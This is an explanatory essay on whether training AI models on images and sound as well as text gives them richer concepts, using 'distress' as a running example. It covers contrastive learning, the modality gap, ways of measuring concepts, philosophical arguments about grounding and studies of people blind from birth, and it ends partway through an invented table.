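# Whether multimodal training gives AI models richer concepts than text-only training

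## What the question asks and how a model joins images, sound and text

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of writing. A text-only model learns only from writing. A multimodal model also learns from images, sound or video, and one that takes images and text is called a vision-language model. The extra material lets a model describe a photograph, but it is much less clear whether it also gives the model richer concepts, including abstract ones that no single photograph shows. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) gave a reason to care about the answer, arguing that people and AI systems can hardly share values until they share the concepts in which people state those values.

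A model can learn from text what causes distress (a bereavement, a debt, a lost child), which words are close to it in meaning, and what people do to relieve it. Photographs add faces and posture, such as a crumpled mouth or hunched shoulders. Recordings add crying and a strained voice. The claim is that training on all of these links the word "distress" to the cues in one shared space, which makes the concept richer. MIT CSAIL's *Artificial intelligence system learns concepts shared across video, audio, and text* describes a small version of such a link. Its system can connect video of a baby crying to the spoken word "crying" because it was trained to map similar content from both sources to the same one of 1,000 shared vectors.

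Text contains these cues as descriptions. The training data of a text-only model include a great many novels, which describe wet eyes and breaking voices at length, but no images of the faces or recordings of the voices.

A concept is what a person or model uses to sort, relate and reason about things of a kind, such as chairs or distress. A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for an input, usually a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Conceptual structure covers the features a model's concepts include and how those concepts relate to one another. Researchers can read representations directly, but they have to infer concepts and can infer them wrongly. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that was often right but had the wrong concept of a wolf, because it applied the word "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. They connect such failures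 to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how words become linked to the things they stand for. Grounding here means a link between a word and something nonverbal, such as perception, feeling or action.

### A joint embedding space

One way to join pictures and words is to give each its own encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector, and to train the two encoders together so that matching inputs land close together in a joint embedding space. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by looking for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They started the query list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

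Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly, so they switched to an easier task. Given a batch of N images and N captions, the encoders have to show which of the N × N possible pairings are the real ones. The training signal for this task is the contrastive loss, which many papers call InfoNCE. Write x_i for the vector of image i and y_j for the vector of caption j, both scaled to length one, so that their product x_i · y_j is the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). The image-to-text half of the loss is

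$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The number τ is the temperature, and a small τ magnifies small differences between similarities. The text-to-image half of the loss compares each caption with all the images, and the full loss is the average of the two halves.

Here is a batch of three pairs. The similarities are invented, and τ is set at 0.1 to keep the arithmetic readable.

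| Photo | "a child in distress" | "a man laughing" | "a wooden chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| crying child | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| laughing man | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| chair | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Dividing the crying child's row by 0.1 gives 3, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 30.2. The right caption's share is 20.1 / 30.2 = 0.665, so the loss for this photo is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. The same steps give 0.35 for the laughing man and 0.08 for the chair, a mean of 0.28. The same steps down the columns give 0.52, 0.27 and 0.08, a mean of 0.29. The loss for the batch is about 0.28, compared with ln 3, or 1.10, for blind guessing among three.

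Training then changes both encoders to bring this number down. It pushes the photo's vector harder away from wrong captions with larger shares. "A man laughing" holds 0.245 of the crying child's row and "a wooden chair" only 0.090, so the push away from the laughing caption is almost three times as strong. The loss falls as soon as the vectors hold enough information to tell the captions in a batch apart, and further detail doesn't lower it. In the batch above, distinguishing tears from a grin would be enough. CLIP's real batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes the matching far harder, but training will still do little to encode the difference between distress and exhaustion if few captions depend on it.

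The same loss also works for sound. In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) joined six kinds of input: images and video, text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. They didn't need data for every combination because they paired each of the other kinds with images or video, such as text with web images and sound with the video it came from. The model never trained on sound paired with text, but the two still lined up because training had fitted both to images. On ESC, a benchmark with 50 classes of sound, ImageBind chose the right written label 66.9% of the time, compared with 2.75% for a random baseline and 68.6% for AudioCLIP, an earlier system that did train on sounds with class names. The best supervised system reached 97.0%.

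So the model can link the written word "crying" to the sound of crying through video of people crying. But Girdhar and colleagues took their image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and froze them while training the sound encoder. This changed where the model placed sounds but left the vector for "crying" unchanged, which counts against saying that the training enriched the word.

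### The modality gap

Images and texts can stay well apart inside a joint embedding space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) plotted CLIP's vectors for 5,000 captioned images and found the images and captions in two regions that did not overlap. The centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, and the maximum possible distance between two vectors in that space is 2. The researchers called this separation the modality gap and also found it in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

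The worked batch helps show how a well-trained model can have such a gap. Subtracting 0.2 from all nine similarities leaves every share unchanged, because the contrastive loss depends only on differences within a row or column. CLIP's learned temperature of 0.01 adds to the effect. At that value, the right caption gets more than 99.99% of the total in the crying child's row, so further training does very little to bring the photo and caption closer, even though their similarity of 0.30 means they are still about 73 degrees apart.

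Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues traced it to the encoders' random starting weights. Each untrained network maps its inputs into a narrow cone, two networks produce two cones, and the contrastive loss then keeps the cones apart. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested this by giving two encoders identical starting weights and feeding both of them images of handwritten digits, so there was no initial gap and only one modality. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of vectors separated almost at once. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports a gap under idealised conditions and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap" instead. The digit experiment seems to me the strongest evidence that the loss can produce a gap by itself, because it leaves few other explanations,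 though the starting cones may also contribute in other cases.

Narrowing the gap does not always improve performance either. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two attempts to narrow it after training that reported worse performance on later tasks. Mager and colleagues instead changed the loss to contrast each image with other images as well as captions, which narrowed the gap and improved classification on all four of their image benchmarks.

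In a space like CLIP's, a caption about distress lies closer to an image of a crying face than a caption about chairs does. But the distress caption is probably even closer to the chairs caption, because both are text. The gap between text and images means that the link between the word and the face shows up only when we compare distances from text to images.

### Attaching vision to a language model, or mixing it in from the start

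CLIP matches pictures with captions, but it does not write or reason in sentences. Most systems that can both process pictures and write start from a language model already trained on text. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Builders link an image encoder, often CLIP's own or a related one, to the language model through a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. A picture then enters the model as a series of extra "words" in the prompt. The builders train the connector, either alone or with some or all of the language model, on images with text. If the encoder comes from CLIP, the language model receives only the image information that contrastive training preserved.

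The remaining design, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls native multimodal pre-training, trains one model on mixed data from the beginning. Images become sequences of patch vectors, which are placed among the text and pass through the same network. In the version the paper defines, the loss applies only to the text, so images shape the model only to the extent that they help it predict words. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) also trained their models to predict the visual content.

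Google's Gemma 4 12B uses the native design. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google trained it from scratch and replaced the separate vision and audio encoders with light projection layers, so that patches of pixels and 40-millisecond slices of sound go almost directly into the language model. Harwath and colleagues tested where the model combines these inputs by giving it recorded speech and varying the text and image that came with it. In the first 12 of its 48 layers, these changes hardly affected the representation of the speech, even when the text asked about the speaker's emotion. The early layers had in effect become an audio encoder, and the model mixed speech with the other inputs in later layers.

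Attaching an encoder is still the common method in 2026. Harwath and colleagues say that most multimodal language models use it, and the other members of the Gemma 4 family do too. Early mixing is becoming more common, as Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) also observe in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*. The label "native" needs care, though. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, is called native, but Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, quotes the developer as saying that it was built by further training Kimi K2, a text-only model, on about 15 trillion mixed tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a piece of an image).

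### What "richer" could mean

A model's concept of distress could be richer in three senses, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Coverage means that more features can be read out of the representation. A multimodal model has better coverage than a text-only model if its vector for "distress" shows that distressed people tend to hunch and the text-only model's vector does not. Fit means that the relations between concepts are closer to human ones. For example, distress sits near grief and far from relief, about as people would place them. Use means that the model draws on the information when it reasons. A model might encode the link between distress and a strained voice but never use it when a user writes that her brother "sounded odd on the phone".

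A model can gain many visual features of distress without its concepts of emotion being arranged any more like a person's. Training on text alone can also produce an arrangement much like a person's.

### Training effect and input effect

Suppose a vision-language model judges a stranger's distress better from a photograph and a description than a text-only model does from the description alone. The photograph may account for the whole difference, because it contains information that the description left out, and a model can use that information without any change in its concept of distress. To separate the effect of training from the effect of seeing an image at test time, researchers have to give both models the same words and no picture.

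Some builders train only the connector and leave the language model's weights unchanged. On a prompt without images, the model then computes exactly what it computed before, so all its gains come from the image input. Multimodal training can change how a model processes the word "distress" in plain text only if it changes the language model's weights.

Testing whether multimodal training makes a difference requires a matched pair, meaning a text-only model and a multimodal model that share a language backbone and differ mainly in multimodal training. Unmatched models usually also differ in size, training data and age, and any of these could explain a difference in results. Tong and colleagues point out that when a multimodal model is built on an already trained backbone, it is hard to tell what the model learned from multimodal training, because the backbone already holds a great deal of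 knowledge. They therefore trained their models from scratch.

Two models that differ mainly in whether they had multimodal training can also differ in other ways that affect the comparison. Kimi K2.5, for example, was trained on trillions more tokens than Kimi K2, and some of those tokens were text. If K2.5 does better, the cause could be the additional training rather than the multimodal data.

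Captions are another problem, because image data also add new text. Tong and colleagues compared a baseline trained on 520 billion text tokens with models that received about as many additional multimodal tokens. Models given video without captions predicted ordinary text about as well as the baseline, or slightly better. Models given captioned images predicted it worse than those trained on any other mixture. The researchers suspect that the captions, whose wording differs from ordinary prose, are more to blame than the pictures. Captions could also explain an improvement, since a model might learn about distress from the captions under photographs of crying people, without help from the photographs. A third model, trained with the captions but not the pictures, would separate the effects of the two.

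Researchers comparing multimodal with text-only training must also choose what to hold equal. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments that fixed the language data at 50 billion tokens and added as many as 200 billion tokens of images with text. This keeps the amount of language data the same, but the multimodal model trains for longer. Fixing the total instead means replacing some of the text with image data, which are a poor substitute. Liew and colleagues estimated, mostly from a model of 300 million parameters, that a token of image-caption data helps a model learn plain text about 0.44 times as much as a token of text does.

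The models being compared can also differ in smaller ways. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares image-trained models with a text-only reference. When predicting a word, the reference could use only the current document, while the image-trained models could also use neighbouring documents in their text sequences. This difference may be harmless, but it isn't part of multimodal training.

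### How researchers measure concepts

Two models may use vectors of different lengths, and people have no vectors to inspect. Representational similarity analysis avoids both problems by comparing pairs of items within each system. Researchers list how similar the two items in each pair are for each system, then check whether the lists agree. The following numbers are invented.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
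|---|---|---|---|
| distress and grief | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| grief and relief | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| distress and relief | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Model A's numbers all differ from the human ones, but it ranks the three pairs in the same order as people do, so its rank correlation with them is 1, the highest possible. Model B puts distress and relief close together, perhaps because the words appear in the same sentences, and its rank correlation is −0.5. Three pairs have only six possible orders, so Model A could have matched the human order by chance. Real studies use many more concepts, and a hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs.

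The method measures fit, but Rane and colleagues warn that a good fit does not guarantee that a model uses the concepts as people do.

Models can also be compared with human norms, which are many people's average ratings of how visual, concrete or pleasant a word's meaning is, for example. A researcher can ask a model for the same ratings or try to predict the human ratings from the model's vectors. Norms show which aspects of a word's meaning a model and people differ on. For example, a model might match people on how unpleasant "distress" is but differ on how visual it is. Averages hide disagreement among raters, which may be large for emotion words.

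A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's representations to test what information can be read from them. Mager and colleagues used one to check whether a vector came from an image or a text. To study the concept of distress, a researcher might train a probe to predict from a sentence's vector whether the person in the sentence is likely to be crying. Success would show coverage, but not whether the model itself ever uses the information, since the researcher supplied the classifier.

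To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene in the model. One method, called ablating a direction, is to remove a component of the model's internal state that seems to carry the feature and see which abilities get worse. If h is the internal state and d is a vector of length one that points along the feature, the altered state is h − (h · d)d, which has no component along d. Suppose d carries the visual look of distress. If removing d makes the model worse at judging from a written story who needs help, and removing a random direction does not, the model was relying on d. But d may also carry other information, so researchers have to check which other abilities got worse.

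## Arguments about whether concepts need the senses

Philosophers were debating whether thought needs the senses long before AI models existed. In the AI version of the debate, one side holds that a system trained only on words cannot know what they mean, while the other holds that text already carries most of what matters and that pictures can add to it only incrementally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

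### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains unknown characters only with more unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher it, as codebreakers do, by drawing on that language and some experience of the world. Harnad thought a person with no first language could never get started, and he added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. The situation in the footnote is close to how a text-only model learns.

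His remedy requires only a basic stock of words to have direct contact with the senses. A system first needs iconic representations, which are analogue copies of what reaches the senses and let it tell two horses apart. From these it learns categorical representations, which keep only the features that separate horses from everything else, and the name "horse" attaches to those. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded this way, the definition "zebra = horse & stripes" grounds "zebra" too, so someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one. Images could therefore help a system learn the concept of distress even if no photograph showed it. The system could build the concept from "crying", "loss" and "pain", provided that those words were grounded themselves, which is difficult for "pain" because no camera records it.

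*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses that Harnad was writing only about symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He proposed using neural networks to link names to sensory input. But a text-only model is a neural network without sensory input, and *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several writers extend the grounding problem to representations other than symbols.

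Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression e and an intent i that a speaker can use e to convey, and understanding as recovering i from e. Intents concern things outside language, so the training data of a model trained only on expressions doesn't include them.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers on separate desert islands, who chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the line and poses as one of the two. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only send back praise, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. When a bear attacks her and she asks what she can make out of some sticks,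 it can't help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

Later text-only models give sensible answers to such questions, so the octopus thought experiment was a poor forecast of what models would be able to write. Its narrower point, that the octopus can't pick a coconut out of a row of objects however much it reads, still holds.

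In another of their thought experiments, a model trains on English text and a huge set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They argue that it would fail because it never learned which words go with which things. They accept that a model could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intended, which favours training on captioned images. However, their evidence about children suggests that captioned images may not be enough. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from a screen. Television combines pictures, sound and speech, but like a captioned photograph, it lacks a person who attends to the same thing as the child and responds.

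### Meaning as a word's role

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects the octopus argument's assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. "Justice" and "wit" don't refer to objects, and a "perpetual motion machine" cannot exist, yet people understand all three terms. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. A stamp could be clear glass, too small to see, or a radio tag inside the envelope, and people would still call it a stamp if they paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, someone who knows these relations can work out which objects count as stamps.

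Whether a model can learn such roles from text is a separate question. Piantadosi and Hill describe text as a low-dimensional projection of how people use concepts, and they cite theorems showing that a record of one dimension of a dynamical system can sometimes reveal the geometry of the whole system. This is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that human thought and writing meet the conditions of those theorems. As more direct evidence, they cite researchers who aligned word vectors from two languages without any list of matching words, well enough to translate between them. This suggests that the relations among words carry much more information than Harnad's dictionary example implies, although a reader still has to know one of the two languages to understand the translation.

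Bender and Koller acknowledged that this work would seem to contradict their conclusion if it ever matched ordinary translation systems, but suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. If they rely on that answer, no performance test can settle the dispute, because the two sides are using the word "meaning" differently.

Much of the role of "distress" is available in text, including how it differs from annoyance and what it obliges bystanders to do. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. They compare adding a sense to discovering that water is H₂O, which linked "water" to further concepts although the word already had a meaning. Multimodal training would enrich "distress" in the same way, by linking it to how distress looks and sounds. The gain should be large for a word like "burgundy", small for "treaty", and somewhere in between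 for "distress".

### Thinkers without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the claim that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. A single possible exception would refute the claim. He describes a "pure thinker", a being with no senses or mental imagery that starts by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This description doesn't seem contradictory, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be strong concept empiricism, the view that sensory experience or representation is part of every concept. He replies that the evidence from humans supports this view for concepts such as red but not for mathematical ones, and does little to rule out other kinds of mind.

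Chalmers argues that a pure thinker, one without senses, could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful". Its grasp would be partial, like that of a scientist who knows all about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Access to language would still help it a great deal. It could learn to think about Barack Obama from sentences about him, because the name is connected to him through the people who have used it. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think, but on his account a text-only model would probably have only a partial concept of distress, which has more in common with pain than with prime numbers.

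Image input alone probably would not give a model the full concept of redness. Chalmers says sensing can mean taking in input from the environment, forming picture-like representations, or having conscious experience. The first two do not distinguish multimodal models from text-only ones, because text-only models already take in input and image files are digital just as text is. Nobody knows whether any model has conscious experience. If multimodal models did, they might gain the full concept of redness, but seeing alone would not give them the concept of pain.

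### What a picture leaves open

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", "attached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but would first have to know which local word means "same", and that word's translation is just as undetermined.

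A model that trains on captioned photographs is in much the same position. If the caption of a picture of a crying child contains the word "distress", the word could mean the child, the tears, the sadness or being alone. More pictures rule out many of these meanings. For example, if the word also appears in the caption of a picture of a man on the roof of a flooded house, and he isn't crying, it can't mean the child or the tears.

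Pictures are a poor way to learn the difference between an inner state and its outward signs. Every photograph that shows distress, for example, also shows the look of distress. Text can describe one without the other, as in "she smiled all evening, but she was frantic" or "the actor wept on cue". A model that relied too heavily on pictures could therefore end up with a worse concept of distress than one that had only read about it.

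### The information argument

Text and images together contain at least as much information about a concept as the text alone. This can look like a proof that multimodal models must have richer concepts. Let C be the thing to find out, such as whether a person is in distress, and let T be the text and V the images. The mutual information I(C; T) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about C. The chain rule gives

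$$I(C; T, V) = I(C; T) + I(C; V \mid T) \geq I(C; T)$$

The term I(C; V | T) is the information about C that the images add to the text. It can't be negative, and it is zero if the text already contains everything in the images that bears on C.

In an invented example, half the people in a group are in distress, so learning whether a given person is in distress provides one bit of information. A written note about each person gives the right answer 80% of the time. So does a photograph, and its errors are independent of the note's. The note alone provides 0.28 bits, and the two together provide 0.46. They give the same answer in 68% of cases, and that answer is right 94% of the time. When they differ, each is equally likely to be right. The photograph therefore helps a judge know when to be confident, which is valuable, but a judge who has to answer yes or no for everyone will still be right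 only 80% of the time.

Training can also lose information. A model compresses its data into weights and its input into vectors. If Z is the result, then I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; T, V), because processing cannot add information about C. This is only an upper limit, so the multimodal model's Z may contain less information about distress than a text-only model's Z. This could happen if the loss doesn't reward the relevant detail, as can be the case in contrastive training. It could also happen if images replace some of the text in a fixed training budget, since the chain rule comparison assumes that both models had the same T.

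Even if a multimodal model kept all the extra information, it would gain only in coverage. Mutual information doesn't measure use (whether the model draws on the information) or fit (whether the arrangement of its vectors matches the relations between concepts). Reversibly scrambling the vectors leaves mutual information unchanged, although it might place distress right next to relief.

### What people leave unwritten

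How much images add depends partly on what writers leave out. People seldom write down what everyone can see, a skew known as reporting bias. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, cite work in which smaller language models gave "green" as the colour of bananas, apparently because texts mention unusual colours more often. Larger models make fewer such mistakes. For example, a GPT-4 trained only on text gave brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. With enough text, a model can therefore learn many visual facts despite the bias, at least if someone has written them down.

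Text probably covers the dramatic signs of distress well, because tears and screams are worth writing about. It is likely to be weaker on ordinary signs, such as how long a worried person pauses before answering. Recordings could fill that gap, though photographs have their own bias, because people take more pictures at weddings than during quarrels. Captions also tend to leave out what the picture plainly shows. If nobody writes "hunched shoulders" under a picture of a man with hunched shoulders, a model gets less help connecting the words with the posture.

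### What abstract words are made of

Psychologists disagree about what people draw on to understand an abstract word such as "distress", and their theories lead to different predictions about what multimodal training would add to a model's concept of it.

Lawrence Barsalou argues that thinking of something means partly re-enacting earlier experiences of it. He developed this theory of perceptual symbols in 1999 against the idea of "amodal" symbols, which keep no trace of the senses. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* recounts one of his objections, that nobody had explained how the mind would translate perception into such symbols. His theory also covers abstract words, because people re-enact whole situations and inner states as well as sights and sounds. A person thinking of distress, for example, would partly replay a hospital corridor, a shaking voice and the feeling itself. This theory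 offers the strongest case for multimodal training, since images and sound would supply the corridor and the voice, although the feeling would still be missing.

Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues (2011) found that people recognised abstract words faster than concrete ones when both were equally easy to picture and to place in a context. They attributed this to the stronger emotional associations that abstract words tend to have. On their theory, people learn and understand concrete words mostly through the senses and movement, and abstract words mostly through feeling and language. If they are right, a concept like distress depends mainly on feeling, which text-only and multimodal models both lack. Pictures of faces would provide only indirect evidence of feelings, and novels already provide plenty of that.

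Anna Borghi and colleagues emphasise the role of language and social life in abstract concepts. Things described by the same abstract word often look nothing alike, so learners depend on others to tell them what belongs together, and they still rely on other people's explanations as adults. If this is right, a text-only model has access to much of what makes up an abstract concept. Training on pictures as well should change these concepts little, though conversation and correction might change them more.

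Unlike most abstract words, distress has visible and audible signs, so even the second and third theories allow that images and sound could improve a model's concept of it somewhat. But none of the theories gives a reason to expect images and sound to supply the bodily side of distress. A camera can record a flushed face and a microphone can record fast breathing, but neither can record the tight chest or nausea the person feels. Both kinds of model learn about those sensations mainly from people's descriptions, so text may well be the better source for this part of the concept.

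### People blind from birth

John Locke believed that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much people can learn about appearance without sight. They compared 20 adults blind from birth with two sighted groups, 20 people in the laboratory and 35 online. Participants read animal names in Braille or print, ordered some of the animals by size and height, and sorted 30 into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared which animals each group put together, much as representational similarity analysis compares models.

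| Sorted by | Correlation between the blind and sighted groups | Sighted individuals with the sighted group | Blind individuals with the sighted group | How easily sighted people put it into words (index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on shape and texture, and their average orderings by size and height were almost identical. Individual blind people did less well than these averages suggest, agreeing with the online group on size about 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted people in the laboratory. The blind group also missed some finer distinctions; only the sighted group sorted hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs into a separate group by skin. For colour, the sighted group made consistent piles of white, pink, black and grey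 animals, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern.

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest feature to describe (see the last column of the table). This rules out the simple explanation that they mainly remember what others have told them. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Knowing that a robin is a bird is enough to infer that it has feathers and wings, but not what colour it is. Reporting bias may also contribute, because people may seldom mention a colour even when it is easy to name. In a published reply, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) argued from an analysis of text that sighted people's language is little help in learning the typical colours of animals.

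Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours would help only one object in each pair serve its purpose. Both groups and GPT-4 gave higher numbers for the objects that benefit from many colours. Blind individuals' answers correlated at 0.59 with the average of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

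A finer comparison measured how much the answers differed within each pair. GPT-4 correlated at 0.60 with the blind group but at only 0.23 with the sighted group, which was not statistically significant. This is only a hint, since there were just 30 pairs, but we would expect it if the model and blind people both lacked something that sighted people get from looking. The model's explanations are less informative, since its explanation for its answer about manuals referred to "most I've seen" when it had never seen one.

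Brain scans show a similar split. In 2020 Wang, Bi and colleagues compared how the brains of blind and sighted people represent the colours of familiar objects. A region in the left temporal lobe represented these colours in both groups, while other regions did so only in the sighted. Yanchao Bi argued in a 2021 review that the brain stores such knowledge in two forms, one from the senses and one from language. If so, a text-only model might acquire something like the language-based form but lack the sensory one, and a test that uses only words could easily miss the difference.

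These studies show that a person can know a great deal about how things look without ever seeing them, but they are weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* that blind people have touch, hearing and other senses. Someone who has handled a cat can build on that experience when told that a panther is a large cat. Blind people also learned language from people who responded to them, an interaction that Bender and Koller found missing from television. But a model has the advantage of training on far more text than anyone could read, and it may remember facts that a blind person has to infer.

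The analogy between blind people and text-only models is weakest for distress. Someone blind from birth has heard sobbing, felt their own throat tighten, and comforted others and been comforted. If that person understands distress as well as a sighted person does, this shows that a human can understand it without seeing faces. A text-only model also lacks those other experiences, and adding photographs to its training would supply only the sight of faces, which the blind person managed without.

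## Whether models trained separately on text and on images learn the same structure

Comparing text-only models with vision models trained without words is another way to find out what text can supply. If both kinds of model arrange the same things in the same way, text already carries much of the structure in images, and multimodal training has less to add. If the arrangements differ, images hold some structure that text-only models miss, although that structure may not matter for a concept like distress.

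### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on one shared representation of the world, whatever data they train on. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are likewise partial records of the same events, so on this view a large enough model trained on either should recover how the events are related. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

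They also derived the result for an idealised world, in which every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. A contrastive learner in this world trains to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the product of two of its vectors comes to equal, apart from a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

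$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose sobbing occurs in 1% of moments, tissues in 2%, and both together in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in only 0.02% of moments. They occur together 25 times as often as that, so K, the natural log of this ratio, is about 3.2. The frequencies are the same whether photographs or sentences record the events, so models trained on either end up with the same similarities.

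Real photographs and sentences don't match up this way. Huh and colleagues concede that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they suggest that the information two models' inputs share limits how closely the models can agree. The hypothesis therefore gives the least reason to expect agreement on abstract concepts. Agreement about distress would be most limited when people hide what they feel.

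*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but rejects the Platonic view that this structure is a deeper reality. The dispute matters little for the value of multimodal training, because text could make images redundant even if both reflected only what people choose to write about and photograph.

### Colour and space in text-only models

The hypothesis drew on earlier work on colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared text-only models' vectors for 18 common colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. When the words appeared in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.26 in representational similarity analysis. These results were better than chance, but fastText,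 an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, also reached 0.23.

A second test gave much higher numbers. The researchers fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to the positions of 330 colour chips, and it explained about three quarters more of the variation than a control with shuffled colours. But the vector for each chip was an average of the vectors for the names that 51 people had given it. Similar-looking chips get similar mixtures of names, so the averages already contained information about how people see colour, and even arbitrary vectors for the 18 words might have scored well. Simple counts of neighbouring words did nearly as well as the language models.

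Huh and colleagues later built a colour map from the colours that occur together in photographs, and it roughly matched the maps from text.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested language models on spatial words using small grid worlds drawn in text characters, where the position of a special character stood for a word such as "left" or "northeast". They showed the models a few pairings of words and grids and tested them on others. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, GPT-3 could handle directions it had not been shown, even in rotated worlds, but smaller models could not. Rotation makes the usual positions useless, so only the relations between directions can help. Patel and Pavlick concluded that large text-only models may learn enough conceptual structure to need only a little grounding data.

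Colour and space are easier to test than a concept like distress, because each has a few dimensions that researchers can write down in advance. For distress, there is no agreed structure to compare a model with.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare models on arbitrary content, Huh and colleagues used captioned photographs. They gave the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. If A_i is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in the vision model and B_i is the set in the language model, the score for n items is

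$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k}$$

Here is an invented example with five photographs and k = 2.

| Item | Nearest by photograph | Nearest by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| crying child | laughing child, mourner | mourner, laughing child | 2 of 2 |
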